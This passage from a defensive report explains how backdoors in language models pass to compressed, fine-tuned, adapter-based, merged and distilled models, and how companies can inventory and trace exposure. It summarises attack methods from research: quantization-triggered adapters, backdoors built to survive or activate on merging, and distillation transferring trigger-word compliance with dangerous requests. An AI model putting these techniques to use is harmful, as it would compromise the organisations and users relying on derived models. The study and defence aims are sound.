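In the news experiment, one model that had inherited the backdoor in weakened form gave the planted response 40% of the time when the trigger was present. That figure doesn't measure how likely a fine-tuned model is to inherit a backdoor. To estimate that likelihood, researchers would have to fine-tune many models from the same poisoned base, in the ways that companies do, and count how many still respond to the trigger.

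Suppose researchers fine-tune 100 models from a poisoned model, and the planted response appears for 40% of triggered inputs on average. All 100 models may have inherited the backdoor, each giving the response 40% of the time. Or 40 models may give it every time and the other 60 never, in which case only 40 inherited it. Testing a single model cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

A 40% success rate is also useful to an attacker who can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Attempts with similar inputs tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure could be lower.

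### Models with adapters

An adapter adds to the base model's calculations without changing its weights. For an input *x*, a layer of the base model calculates *Wx*, where *W* is a large table of weights. With an adapter attached, the layer calculates *Wx + BAx*, where *A* and *B* are much smaller tables. Training the adapter changes only *A* and *B*. A backdoor can come from either the base or the adapter.

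If the base model is poisoned, the backdoor remains in its weights *W* whichever adapter a company attaches. A clean adapter may weaken or mask the planted behaviour, as other fine-tuning can, but detaching the adapter restores the original poisoned model.

If only the adapter is poisoned, the backdoor affects only the applications that load that adapter. Some software serves many adapters from a single copy of the base model, so one application can be exposed while another on the same server is not. Records that list only the base model won't show which applications are exposed.

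Adapters are also easy to copy and alter. Hugging Face hosts more than 3,000 for the Llama models alone, according to Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*. They showed that an attacker can poison a published adapter without having its training data. The attacker has a language model write examples of the adapter's task, uses them to train a heavily poisoned version, and then blends that version with the original, keeping the original's settings where they matter most for normal work. The researchers did this with six public adapters, including one for medical questions and one for database queries. When the trigger was absent, four of the six blended adapters gave the planted response 50–70% less often than adapters poisoned by earlier methods, which made them harder to notice.

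An adapter can also contain a backdoor that appears only when the base model is compressed. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left the base model untouched and trained an adapter to respond to the small rounding errors that compression causes. Using the same inputs for both, they trained it to give the right answer with a full-precision base and the attacker's answer with a compressed one.

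The tests covered adapters for moderating content, judging the tone of financial news and choosing which software function to call. The moderation adapter was supposed to block requests about a restricted subject, such as controlled drugs. With a full-precision base model, it wrongly labelled 7% of them safe, the same as the honest adapter it was made from. With the base model compressed to the NF4 format, it wrongly labelled 71% safe, compared with 8% for the honest adapter. Across the three tasks and five compression methods, the attack succeeded between 48% and 100% of the time. An ordinary poisoned adapter, by contrast, gave the attacker's answer at least 94% of the time at full precision, so a test before compression could have exposed it. In one case, with the function-calling adapter under one compression method, the attack also caused many mistakes on requests the attacker had not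 targeted.

### Merged models

Merging combines the weights of several models, normally fine-tuned from the same base, without further training. The merging software subtracts the base's weights from each model's weights, leaving the changes that fine-tuning made. It then adds a weighted mixture of those changes to the base. If three models are weighted equally, the changes that make up a backdoor in one of them shrink to about a third of their original size, which may be too small to have any effect.

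Yuan, Xu and colleagues merged a backdoored version of Llama-3-8B with two clean ones (*Merge Hijacking*, 2025). All four merging methods they tried completely disabled an ordinary backdoor that had worked every time before merging. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked 92–100% of the time.

To make the backdoor survive merging, the researchers trained one model on poisoned data and another on a clean copy of the same data. They subtracted one set of weights from the other to isolate the changes responsible for the backdoor. They randomly discarded some of those changes, mostly the smaller ones, then enlarged the rest and doubled them to offset the dilution caused by merging. The backdoor still worked every time in a merger for six tasks. It also had a high success rate when the poisoned model made up only 20% of a three-model mixture, but became less effective at lower shares.

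A backdoor can also stay dormant until someone merges the poisoned model with another. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned one model from each of three families, with 8 billion or 9 billion parameters. Before merging, the poisoned models complied with none of the dangerous requests in the test, with or without the trigger. After being merged with clean models, they complied with 86–96% of the requests that contained the trigger.

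The method leaves the poisoned model's weights just short of the point where the model would start to comply, and merging shifts them past it. Since the attacker does not know which models a victim will merge with it, the training simulates many possible shifts and concentrates on those most likely to suppress the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues adapted the earlier merge-resistant backdoor to the same purpose, it succeeded at most 47% of the time after merging, so designs that survive in one setting may fail in another.

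The merged model therefore needs its own check, even if the models that went into it have passed one. A detector called BEAT was little better than guessing at spotting triggered requests to the poisoned models before merging, but it was highly accurate after merging. One model can also go into many merges. The popular Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, already has more than 160 merged descendants.

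### Distilled models

A student model can inherit a backdoor through distillation because it learns to imitate the teacher's responses. The student receives none of the teacher's weights and may be a different size, and comparing the two models' files will not show that one was distilled from the other.

*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba researchers, compared two ways of training a student model from a teacher model. In the simpler one, the teacher writes an answer to each training prompt and the student learns to reproduce it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer. At each step, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

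Suppose a student model has begun its reply to a dangerous request with "I" and gives the next token a 90% probability of being "can't" and 10% of being "can". If the prompt contains no trigger, the poisoned teacher gives the same probabilities, so training changes nothing. If the prompt contains the trigger, the teacher might give "can't" 20% and "can" 80%. The study measures disagreement by adding up *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the possible tokens, where *p* is the student's probability and *q* the teacher's. The trigger raises this sum from 0 to about 1.15, and training reduces it by making "can" more likely. After enough such prompts, the student learns to respond differently when the trigger is present, even though nobody has shown it a harmful answer.

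Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers discarded every harmful answer a student wrote during training, and the backdoor still passed to the students. In the second, they averaged the teacher's probabilities for matching prompts with and without the trigger, which removed the difference between the two. The students then responded almost identically to both kinds of prompt.

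The main experiments used four pairs of models:

- Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters in both teacher and student
- Llama-3.2, from 3 billion to 1 billion
- Qwen2.5, from 7 billion to 1.5 billion
- Qwen3, from 32 billion to 8 billion

The planted behaviour was to comply with dangerous requests. Each trigger was an uncommon but natural word, such as "procure" in place of "order". Each student model started without the backdoor and was trained on about 10,000 prompts. When about 50 of those prompts (0.5%) contained the trigger, the attack succeeded between 31.7% and 71.7% of the time, depending on the pair.

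The researchers compared the two methods using the pair of 3-billion-parameter Llama models, with the trigger in 2% of prompts. The attack succeeded 89.2% of the time after on-policy distillation and 56.7% after training on the teacher's fixed answers. Part of this difference arose because the on-policy student had become less safe in general, since it also complied with 15.8% of dangerous requests without the trigger, compared with 6.7% for the other student. After subtracting these figures, the rate is still higher for on-policy distillation, at about 73 percentage points compared with 50. When the researchers kept the same measure of disagreement but applied it to answers the teacher had written in advance, success fell to 53.3%. The stronger transfer therefore seems to come from training the student on its own answers.

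These students had at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiments covered only text, mostly in single exchanges. The trigger also had to occur in the training prompts for the student to inherit the backdoor. If a company distils a poisoned teacher using its own prompts, they may never include an obscure trigger phrase, so the student should have little chance to learn the response. The company has less protection if the attacker supplied the prompts along with the teacher, or if the trigger is a topic that comes up in the company's normal work.

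### How to treat each kind of derived model

No published survey appears to have measured how often derived models in use inherit a backdoor. The likelihoods below are judgements based on the experiments and on how each process works. A low likelihood can justify testing a model later than others, but not skipping the test, because the defender rarely knows what kind of backdoor the attacker built.

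| Type of derivation | Likelihood of inheritance | Strength of evidence | Treat as exposed until tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Certain | Conclusive if the hashes match | Yes |
| Compressed copy | High, even if the original seemed clean | Strong for backdoors designed for compression; thinner for ordinary ones | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model | High, though the backdoor may be weaker | Moderate: few backdoors and later tasks tested | Yes |
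| Suspected base with a clean adapter | High, though the adapter may mask the backdoor | Moderate: follows from how adapters work, with few direct tests | Yes |
| Sound base with a suspected adapter | High, but the backdoor may appear only after compression | Strong: several attacks on different tasks | Yes |
| Sound base without the suspected adapter | None from that adapter | Conclusive if nobody has merged the adapter into the base | No |
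| Merged model | Low for an ordinary backdoor, high for one designed for merging | Moderate: two studies, on models of 7 billion to 9 billion parameters | Yes |
| Distilled model | Substantial if the trigger occurs in the training prompts, otherwise probably low | Moderate: one detailed study of small students | Yes |

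## Building an inventory that links models to business uses

A warning about poisoning usually names a model, an adapter or a dataset. To act on the warning, a company needs to know which of its applications depend on that component, what those applications do and who can switch them off. Different people hold these facts. A data scientist may remember which open model the team started from, and a platform engineer knows which server runs the resulting model. Only the procurement manager may know that staff approve contracts based on the model's summaries. A model inventory records these facts in one place before a warning arrives.

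Software companies had to do this work in a hurry in December 2021, when researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging library. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026), the library was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Poisoned models are harder to find. A scanner can often recognise a library inside a program by its name and version, but a fine-tuned model may carry no trace of its parent's name.

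### The inventory as a graph

The inventory works better as a graph than as a spreadsheet with one row per application, because one model can serve several applications, one application can use several models, and a merged model has several parents. The graph consists of items, such as models and applications, and links that show how one item depends on another.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
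| Model or adapter | trained on | Dataset |
| Model | derived from | Base model, teacher or merged model |
| Application or agent | runs on | Model |
| Application or agent | loads | Adapter |
| Application or agent | uses output from | Another application or agent |
| Application or agent | supports | Business process |
| Application or process | belongs to | Owner |

For example, a wholesaler uses an application to summarise supplier contracts. The application runs on a 4-bit model, which the company made by compressing its own fine-tuned version of an open model, here called Larch-8B (an invented name). If a warning names Larch-8B, a search of the inventory can follow the "derived from" links from that model through the fine-tuned version to the compressed one. It can then follow the "runs on" link to the summariser, and from there reach contract approval and the head of procurement. The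 same search finds any other application that runs on either derived model. In a spreadsheet that listed only the compressed file's name, a search for Larch-8B would find no match.

Each "derived from" link should include the method used, because a compressed copy and a distilled student model are not equally likely to inherit a backdoor. Links also need start and end dates. If an application ran on a suspected model until October, staff may still be relying on summaries it produced in September.

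The "uses output from" link records indirect dependencies, which are easier to miss. Suppose the finance team has a payment-forecasting tool that reads the wholesaler's contract summaries but runs on an unrelated model. That model doesn't have the backdoor, but a penalty clause missing from a summary would still distort the tool's forecasts.

### The fields of a useful entry

A model's name is a poor identifier because the files behind it can change. Hugging Face gives every saved change to a repository a commit hash, a code that identifies the revision. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026) recommends putting this code in the model's identifier and adding the file name if the repository holds several compressed versions. One of its examples, Qwen3-8B-GGUF, has four such versions at different precisions. An inventory entry with only the repository's name could refer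 to any of them, and a backdoor designed to take effect when a model is compressed might work in only some.

The company should also record a hash of each model file. A commit hash helps only while someone can look up the repository, but a file hash can still identify a copy after the hub has deleted the model or a colleague has renamed the file.

The remaining fields describe what the model can affect. They include what the application may read, what it may change, who reviews its output and which tested alternative could take over. A complete entry for the wholesaler's summariser might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

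| Field | Entry | How the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Contract summariser, version 2.3 | Release record |
| Business use | Approval of supplier contracts, about 400 a month | Head of procurement, 3 November |
| Owners | Head of procurement; platform team | Staff directory |
| Model file | contracts-8b-q4.gguf, SHA-256 9f31…c07a | Hash computed on the server, 1 December |
| Derived from | contracts-8b, by 4-bit compression; before that Larch-8B, commit 5be2…0d14, by fine-tuning | Build log |
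| Base model's teacher | Undisclosed by publisher | Publisher's model card, 12 September |
| Fine-tuning data | 6,200 past contracts with summaries, SHA-256 41d8…e93b | Build log |
| Adapters | None | Server settings |
| Chat template | SHA-256 b7e0…55f2, identical to the publisher's | Line-by-line comparison |
| Host | Company server; llama.cpp | Server settings |
| May read | Supplier contracts, including prices | Access settings |
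| May change | The summary field in the contract database | Access settings |
| Output review | A manager reads every summary and compares one in ten with the contract | Interview with two managers |
| Fallback | A model from another family; passed a test on 150 contracts | Test report, 20 October |
| In service | Since 6 October; version 3 of the model before that | Release record |

The review field should describe what the reviewer does, because "human review: yes" would hide a weakness here. A manager who reads only the summary can't tell that it omits a clause. If managers check a random one in ten summaries against the contracts, and two contracts with the trigger arrive in a month, the chance that they check at least one of those two is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The fallback comes from another model family because a model descended from Larch-8B could carry the same backdoor.

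The third column applies a lesson from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team there designed a form with ten categories of questions about a model and tried it on the laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3. Many questions were about facts that the publisher had never released or that nobody could verify. Filling in the form by hand was also too slow to do at scale. The team recommended recording a source and a confidence level with each answer, accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and separating questions for a model's developer from questions for the organisation that runs it.

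Recording a model's teacher as "undisclosed" is more useful than leaving the field blank, because a blank could mean that nobody asked. An "undisclosed" entry shows that the model might be affected whenever a warning names a possible teacher.

### Bills of materials and where they stop

A company can fill in some of the technical fields from an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. A supplier can provide one with a product, or the company can generate one for a model it downloads.

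The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list ordinary software components. OWASP, the security non-profit, develops CycloneDX, and the Linux Foundation hosts SPDX. According to Zhang and colleagues, CycloneDX added fields for models and datasets in version 1.5, released in June 2023. SPDX added its own in version 3.0. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) made CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard.

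CycloneDX treats a model as a component with an identifier, a version, a supplier and a "pedigree". The pedigree lists the model's ancestors, each of which can have its own bill of materials, so software can trace the model's lineage. According to OWASP CycloneDX's guide, publishers should record fine-tuning, compression, format conversion, pruning and adapters in the pedigree. But in the guide's example, the entry for the parent model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, has no revision or file hash, so if a warning covered only one revision of the parent, readers couldn't tell whether the derived model came from it. The guide also leaves chat templates to general-purpose extension fields, so publishers may record them differently or not at all.

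In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. They include a model identifier, a hash of the weights or model file, the datasets, and the model's lineage, including any model that the developer distilled or fine-tuned. Lineage has no field of its own, though, and is included in a general description of the model. Someone who lacks the model file may enter "unknown" for the hash. The list is voluntary and leaves out the chat template, although a hash of a GGUF file would cover the template inside it.

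These documents usually don't show how a particular company uses a model. The G7 list includes the "intended application area", but its examples are as broad as "finance" and "medical/healthcare". CycloneDX has a field for use cases, but the examples in the guide are generic, such as summarising long research papers. A publisher can't know that a wholesaler uses its model to approve 400 contracts a month. The company using the model has to link the supplier's document to its own records, which it can do reliably only if both contain the same file hash or exact identifier.

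The working group also considered adding an AI system's level of autonomy, which it recognised could help to assess the damage from a compromise. It decided not to make this a separate element, partly because countries may deal with it through other rules. SPDX 3.0 does have a field for autonomy, but a response team could not tell from "acts autonomously" whether an agent can send email or only draft it.

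CycloneDX 2.0 may narrow the gap, although someone inside the company will still have to supply the business facts. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, the new version will link business objectives to use cases and requirements. It will also record which tools an agent may call, where a person must approve its actions and what observers have seen it do. OWASP planned to release it in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December.

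### How complete the published records are

A format with a field for every ancestor is of little use if publishers leave the field empty. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) examined how much information Hugging Face repositories provide. Of 2.94 million public models, the study kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 3%. An OWASP tool then read each repository, produced a CycloneDX document and scored its completeness out of 100.

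The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. The averages for the five parts of the score were very uneven:

| Part of the document | Points available | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that the format requires | 20 | 100% |
| Basic facts, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Model card, including datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% |
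| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68% |

These figures add up to 57 points, and the tool then deducts a penalty for missing fields. Even 54 is inflated, because every valid document earns the 20 points for required fields, which describe the document itself, such as its format and serial number. Without those points, the average before penalties is 37 out of 80, or 46%.

A field can also be filled in without being informative. Nearly every document had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text. None of the documents recorded an intended use. Model cards on the hub often discuss intended uses, so the tool probably doesn't extract them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may influence which fields appear.

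The dataset field is the most relevant of those measured for tracing poison. Only 39% of the documents listed any dataset. The share was 37.5% among the 82,591 text-generation models, so a search of these documents for a poisoned dataset could find matches only among that portion of the language models. Even those models may have been trained on datasets that their documents don't list. The study's list of fields doesn't include the base model or a file hash, so it doesn't show how often a company could trace a model's ancestry from such a document.

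A high score is weak evidence that a model is safe. The 269 top-scoring models included many GGUF copies of well-known models. Anyone who uploads a copy can reuse the original's documentation and could alter the chat template without lowering the score.

### What a signature proves

A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. A digital signature can also show who made them. The publisher's software computes a hash of every model file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the list and that the files still match it. Nathanson and colleagues demonstrated the hash check on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When they changed one byte in one file, their system blocked it from loading.

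Signatures offer some protection if an intruder replaces a model on its official page, because the intruder can't produce a valid signature without the publisher's secret key. This works only if the publisher keeps that key off the model hub and users get the public key from somewhere the intruder doesn't control.

A signature doesn't prove anything about how a model was trained. A developer who unknowingly collected 250 poisoned web pages will sign the poisoned weights in good faith. An attacker can produce a valid signature for an altered model by signing it under a name of their own. Compressing or fine-tuning a model creates new files that the original signature doesn't cover, so whoever made the new version would have to sign it.

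*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer sign the datasets, training code, settings and weights, and link each signed item to those that went into it. This would help after a warning about a dataset, because the company could follow the links from the dataset to the weights. The paper also lists detecting data poisoning as a use, but a hash can reveal only changes made after someone recorded it. If the dataset was already poisoned when the developer signed it, every later check would succeed. The paper cautions that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

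### Finding models that no record mentions

An inventory that relies on teams to register their models will miss some. A developer may have downloaded a model for a trial that became a service without being registered, or a supplier may have added an AI feature to a product the company already used. Each way of searching for such models misses different ones.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
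|---|---|---|
| Model gateway logs | Which application called which model | Calls that bypass the gateway |
| Network logs | Downloads from hubs and calls to outside AI services | Files that arrived another way; the model behind a supplier's address |
| Servers, laptops and shared drives | Copies of model files | Models that suppliers or cloud providers run |
| Source code and build files | Names of models that the company's programs load | Bought products; names that a program reads from elsewhere |
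| Contracts, invoices and supplier answers | AI services and features in bought products | Anything the supplier doesn't know or won't disclose |

A model gateway is a service that passes applications' requests on to models, so the company can log and redirect them in one place. Its logs are the easiest source because they connect each application directly to a model. But they identify the model only by its name in the gateway. If an engineer replaces the file behind the name "summariser-prod", the logs will look the same, so the gateway's settings need to link each name to the hash of the file it currently refers to.

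Searching for files by extension, such as .gguf or .safetensors, finds many copies of models, but not all. Ollama, for example, stores downloaded models under names made from their hashes, without the usual extension. Checking the contents of large files is more reliable, since every GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF". The team can then compute each file's hash and compare it with the inventory and with hashes on public hubs. Container images, the packaged copies of software that companies install on servers, need a separate search because they can hold model files that an ordinary disk search won't open.

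Source code often specifies the model it loads but may not specify the revision, in which case common loading software fetches the newest version. Two servers built from the same code a month apart could then run different weights. Adding the model's commit hash to the code pins the revision and keeps the inventory entry accurate for longer.

Software can also record models as they load. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) built agents that watch a job inside a secure research environment, intercept model loading and record each model's architecture, settings and file checksum. This catches models whose names never appear in the code. The main trial used a model that predicted cancer outcomes, not a large language model, and did not measure how many forgotten models the method would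 find across a company.

For externally hosted models, the inventory can record the service instead of a file. OWASP's CycloneDX format has entries for outside services, including their addresses and the kinds of data sent to them. The company should keep the results of each search separate so that it can later use the overlap between them to help estimate how many models it has missed.

### When a supplier doesn't name the base model

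In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that a user of the social network X identified Kimi code in the product while changing its base URL, the address to which a program sends its requests to a model.

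Cursor then confirmed the connection. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different measure. By either account, Cursor did far more further training than was done in most experiments on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning, so those experiments offer little guidance on how much hidden behaviour would survive in a model like this.

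Nobody has reported a backdoor in Kimi K2.5. If someone had found one the day after Composer 2 launched, a customer whose inventory listed "Composer 2, made by Cursor" would have had no reason to connect the warning to its own developers' machines. Upgrading to Composer 2.5 would not have removed the dependence on Kimi. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor later published its training method and used it again for Composer 2.5, starting from Kimi K2.5's open weights.

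The way the connection came to light suggests a practical check. Where a contract allows it, a company can route a product's requests through its own gateway and look for model names in them. Finding one is useful evidence, but finding none means little, because the supplier can rename a model or choose it on its own servers. The company should also ask the supplier:

1. Which model and revision serve us, and does this vary by task or region?
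2. Which base models, teachers, adapters and merged models went into it?
3. Who runs the model, and what may they change without telling us?
4. How much notice will we get before the model changes?
5. If a warning names one of its ancestors, how soon will you tell us whether we are exposed?

The second question needs the whole list because a supplier asked only for the "base model" could truthfully name a sound one and leave out a poisoned teacher model.

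### Testing whether one model descends from another

If nobody will say where a model came from, statistical tests can compare it with a suspected parent model. The best test depends on whether the company has the model's weights.

Two models trained separately from random starting weights end up with weights that have no particular relation to each other, even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and often changes them only slightly, so the new model's weights remain recognisably similar to the original's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used this similarity to test all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. The test can miss distillation, because the student model inherits none of its teacher's weights.

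A customer of a hosted service can only compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena developed a test for this case in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the suspected parent and child the same prompts and counted how often both chose the same next token. Any two competent models agree on many tokens, so the researchers also measured the child's agreement with unrelated models. They flagged a pair only if the suspected parent agreed with the child significantly more often than the unrelated models did.

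The test was tried on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. Of the pairs it flagged, 90–95% were parent and child, and it found 80–90% of all such pairs. Businesses often use much larger models, so these rates may not carry over.

The share of correct flags also depends on how many true descendants are in the collection. Suppose a company tests 200 unidentified models against a suspected parent, and ten are descended from it. A test that finds 85% of descendants would catch eight or nine of them. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the other 190, or about four models, nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. That error rate is acceptable if a flag leads to a closer look, but not if a flag automatically shuts down a service.

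Testing a finished product is harder still. The supplier may add hidden instructions, search results or filters to every request, any of which can change the answer. Long further training, like Cursor's, may also make the model less similar to the one it was built from. After a negative result, the ancestry field should therefore stay "unknown" rather than change to "unrelated". An application with a positive result counts as exposed, but the result doesn't show that the backdoor survived.

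### What suppliers have to disclose

European law requires some disclosure, but it doesn't give every business customer a right to know which model a product runs on. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before that date.

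The Act leaves two large gaps for tracing poison. First, it exempts many models released under free and open-source licences from both documentation duties, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. Providers of exempt models must still publish a summary of the training content, but a summary is unlikely to identify 250 poisoned pages. Second, Article 53 doesn't entitle a wholesaler that buys a finished contract-review service to the model's documentation, because the wholesaler is not building an AI system.

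The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products to draw up a software bill of materials. According to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, but most of the regulation applies only from 11 December 2027. Even then, the bill of materials only has to cover a product's top-level dependencies, so it could list Composer 2 but leave out Kimi, the model it is built on. The manufacturer can also decide whether to share the bill of materials with customers.

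International guidance goes further but is not binding. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that following the G7's voluntary list could help a company meet some of its obligations under the AI Act. In July the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which also covers AI systems. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the document raises the number of basic fields from seven to 17, adding component hashes and digital signatures. This gives buyers a recognised list of things to request.

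A model's licence can require disclosure where the law does not. For example, Meta's licence for recent Llama models requires a company that distributes a product containing one to display "Built with Llama". But the customer's best source of rights is usually its contract with the supplier. The contract can require the supplier to name the model and the models it was derived from, give notice before changing them, and say within a fixed number of hours whether a published warning applies.

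## From a warning to a ranked list of applications

A company with an inventory can search it for applications that depend on a poisoned model and decide which to deal with first. There appears to be no public account of a company doing this for a language model with a learned backdoor. But many companies faced a similar task in March 2026, when attackers poisoned the software library LiteLLM.

### The LiteLLM compromise

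LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway that passes requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and locally hosted models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python libraries. Both versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The malicious code searched each machine it ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent what it found to the attackers.

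The research company FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in an analysis described by Willison (2026) in *LiteLLM Hack*. It also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed. A team could therefore install LiteLLM without choosing it. FutureSearch notes that it counted only direct dependencies, so the total excludes packages that relied on one of those 2,337.

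Exposure depended on how a company installed the library. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. A company that installed the newest version from PyPI during those 40 minutes could have received a malicious one. LiteLLM shared scripts that search a company's build logs for the two malicious versions. It also compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with its source code and published hashes of the clean files.

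Companies also needed to know what the library could access. *LiteLLM incident* (Groves, Goyal and Butnaru, 2026) calls the same library a nuisance in a developer's experimental chatbot but a critical problem in an agent that approves purchases and holds credentials for the company's finance system. The distinction is sound because the malware could steal only what it could read. However, the article appeared on the blog of SAP LeanIX, which sells inventory software, and it gives no measurements to support its claim that companies with better inventories contained the attack faster.

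A company that searched for the two bad LiteLLM versions and found neither might still have lost its credentials days earlier through Trivy, a security scanner the attackers had already compromised. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning its version, and that the scanner could read the credentials for publishing releases. Many other companies used Trivy too. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records of 2,188 organisations whose data the attackers appear to have collected, and found that 95% were in the data before 24 March.

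These figures describe possible exposure. The security firm CloudSEK puts the number of potentially exposed companies above 2,500, but it uses "confirmed compromise" only when someone has verified that the malware ran or that an attacker gained access. The same caution applies to models, because a search of the inventory can show which applications are exposed but not which are affected.

### Why a poisoned model is harder to trace

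OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, has an entry for the LiteLLM attack. The entry, *PYSEC-2026-2*, gives the library's name, standard address and affected versions in a form that a scanner can compare with a software bill of materials. Poisoned models appear to have no equivalent catalogue. The non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a list of attack techniques against AI, which has a code for a model compromised in the supply chain. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* cites this code as AML.T0010.003, but it describes a type of attack, so it would be the same for every poisoned model. A warning about a particular model may arrive as a blog post that gives only the model's name.

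Version numbers are another difficulty. A single publisher numbers LiteLLM's releases in order, so users warned about 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 know exactly which releases to look for. An open model has its publisher's revisions, but other people also upload derived models, such as fine-tuned versions, under new names. A range of the publisher's revisions would not include these.

A publisher also cannot patch a model the way it patches a library. The fix for CVE-2026-42208, an ordinary security flaw in LiteLLM, was to upgrade to version 1.83.7 or later. The publisher of a poisoned model can release a retrained one, but that does not fix the derived models already in use. The retrained model may also answer differently on tasks unrelated to the backdoor. It is also hard to tell which older revisions are safe, because there is no readable source code to check the weights against.

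A company may have more time to deal with a backdoor, though, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model, and for some applications that may never happen. By contrast, after a second attack on LiteLLM in October 2026, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious release, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

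### Working out what the warning covers

A response team first needs to identify which files the warning covers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that on the day of the October attack, four Docker tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to malicious images. A publisher can move these labels from one image to another, so a company that had recorded only "main-stable" could not tell from its records whether it had run the malicious version. The same problem arises with a model if the inventory lists "newest revision" instead of a commit hash.

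The malicious release also had a valid signature. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. Staff hid the file containing the key but never revoked the key. In October the attacker used it to reach an account with control over all of LiteLLM's code, then directed the release system to a malicious copy. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system built, signed and published the result. A valid signature is therefore not a reason to exclude a file from the search.

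Early warnings can be wrong. Jensen and Wang say some of LiteLLM's status updates during its investigation turned out to be inaccurate or incomplete. Accounts of the danger period in March also differed. LiteLLM said the files were available for about 40 minutes but advised users to check everything installed until 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* put the period at roughly 09:00 to 13:30. When accounts differ, the team should search the widest plausible period and narrow it later. It should also keep a dated copy of the warning and repeat the search if the publisher revises it.

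The starting point depends on what the warning names:

| The warning names | Start the search from |
|---|---|
| A full-precision model | That model |
| A compressed copy | The copy and the full-precision model it came from |
| An adapter | The adapter and any model that someone has merged it into |
| A dataset | The dataset, which leads to every model trained on it |
| A supplier's product | The model behind it, or the product itself if the supplier won't name the model |

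If the publisher later traces the poison to a dataset or a parent model, the team should add that source as another starting point. Other models may have got the same poison from it, just as companies that never installed LiteLLM were exposed through Trivy.

### The search

The search follows the links in the inventory from the suspected model to the applications. In outline:

```
1. suspects = every model, adapter and dataset in the inventory
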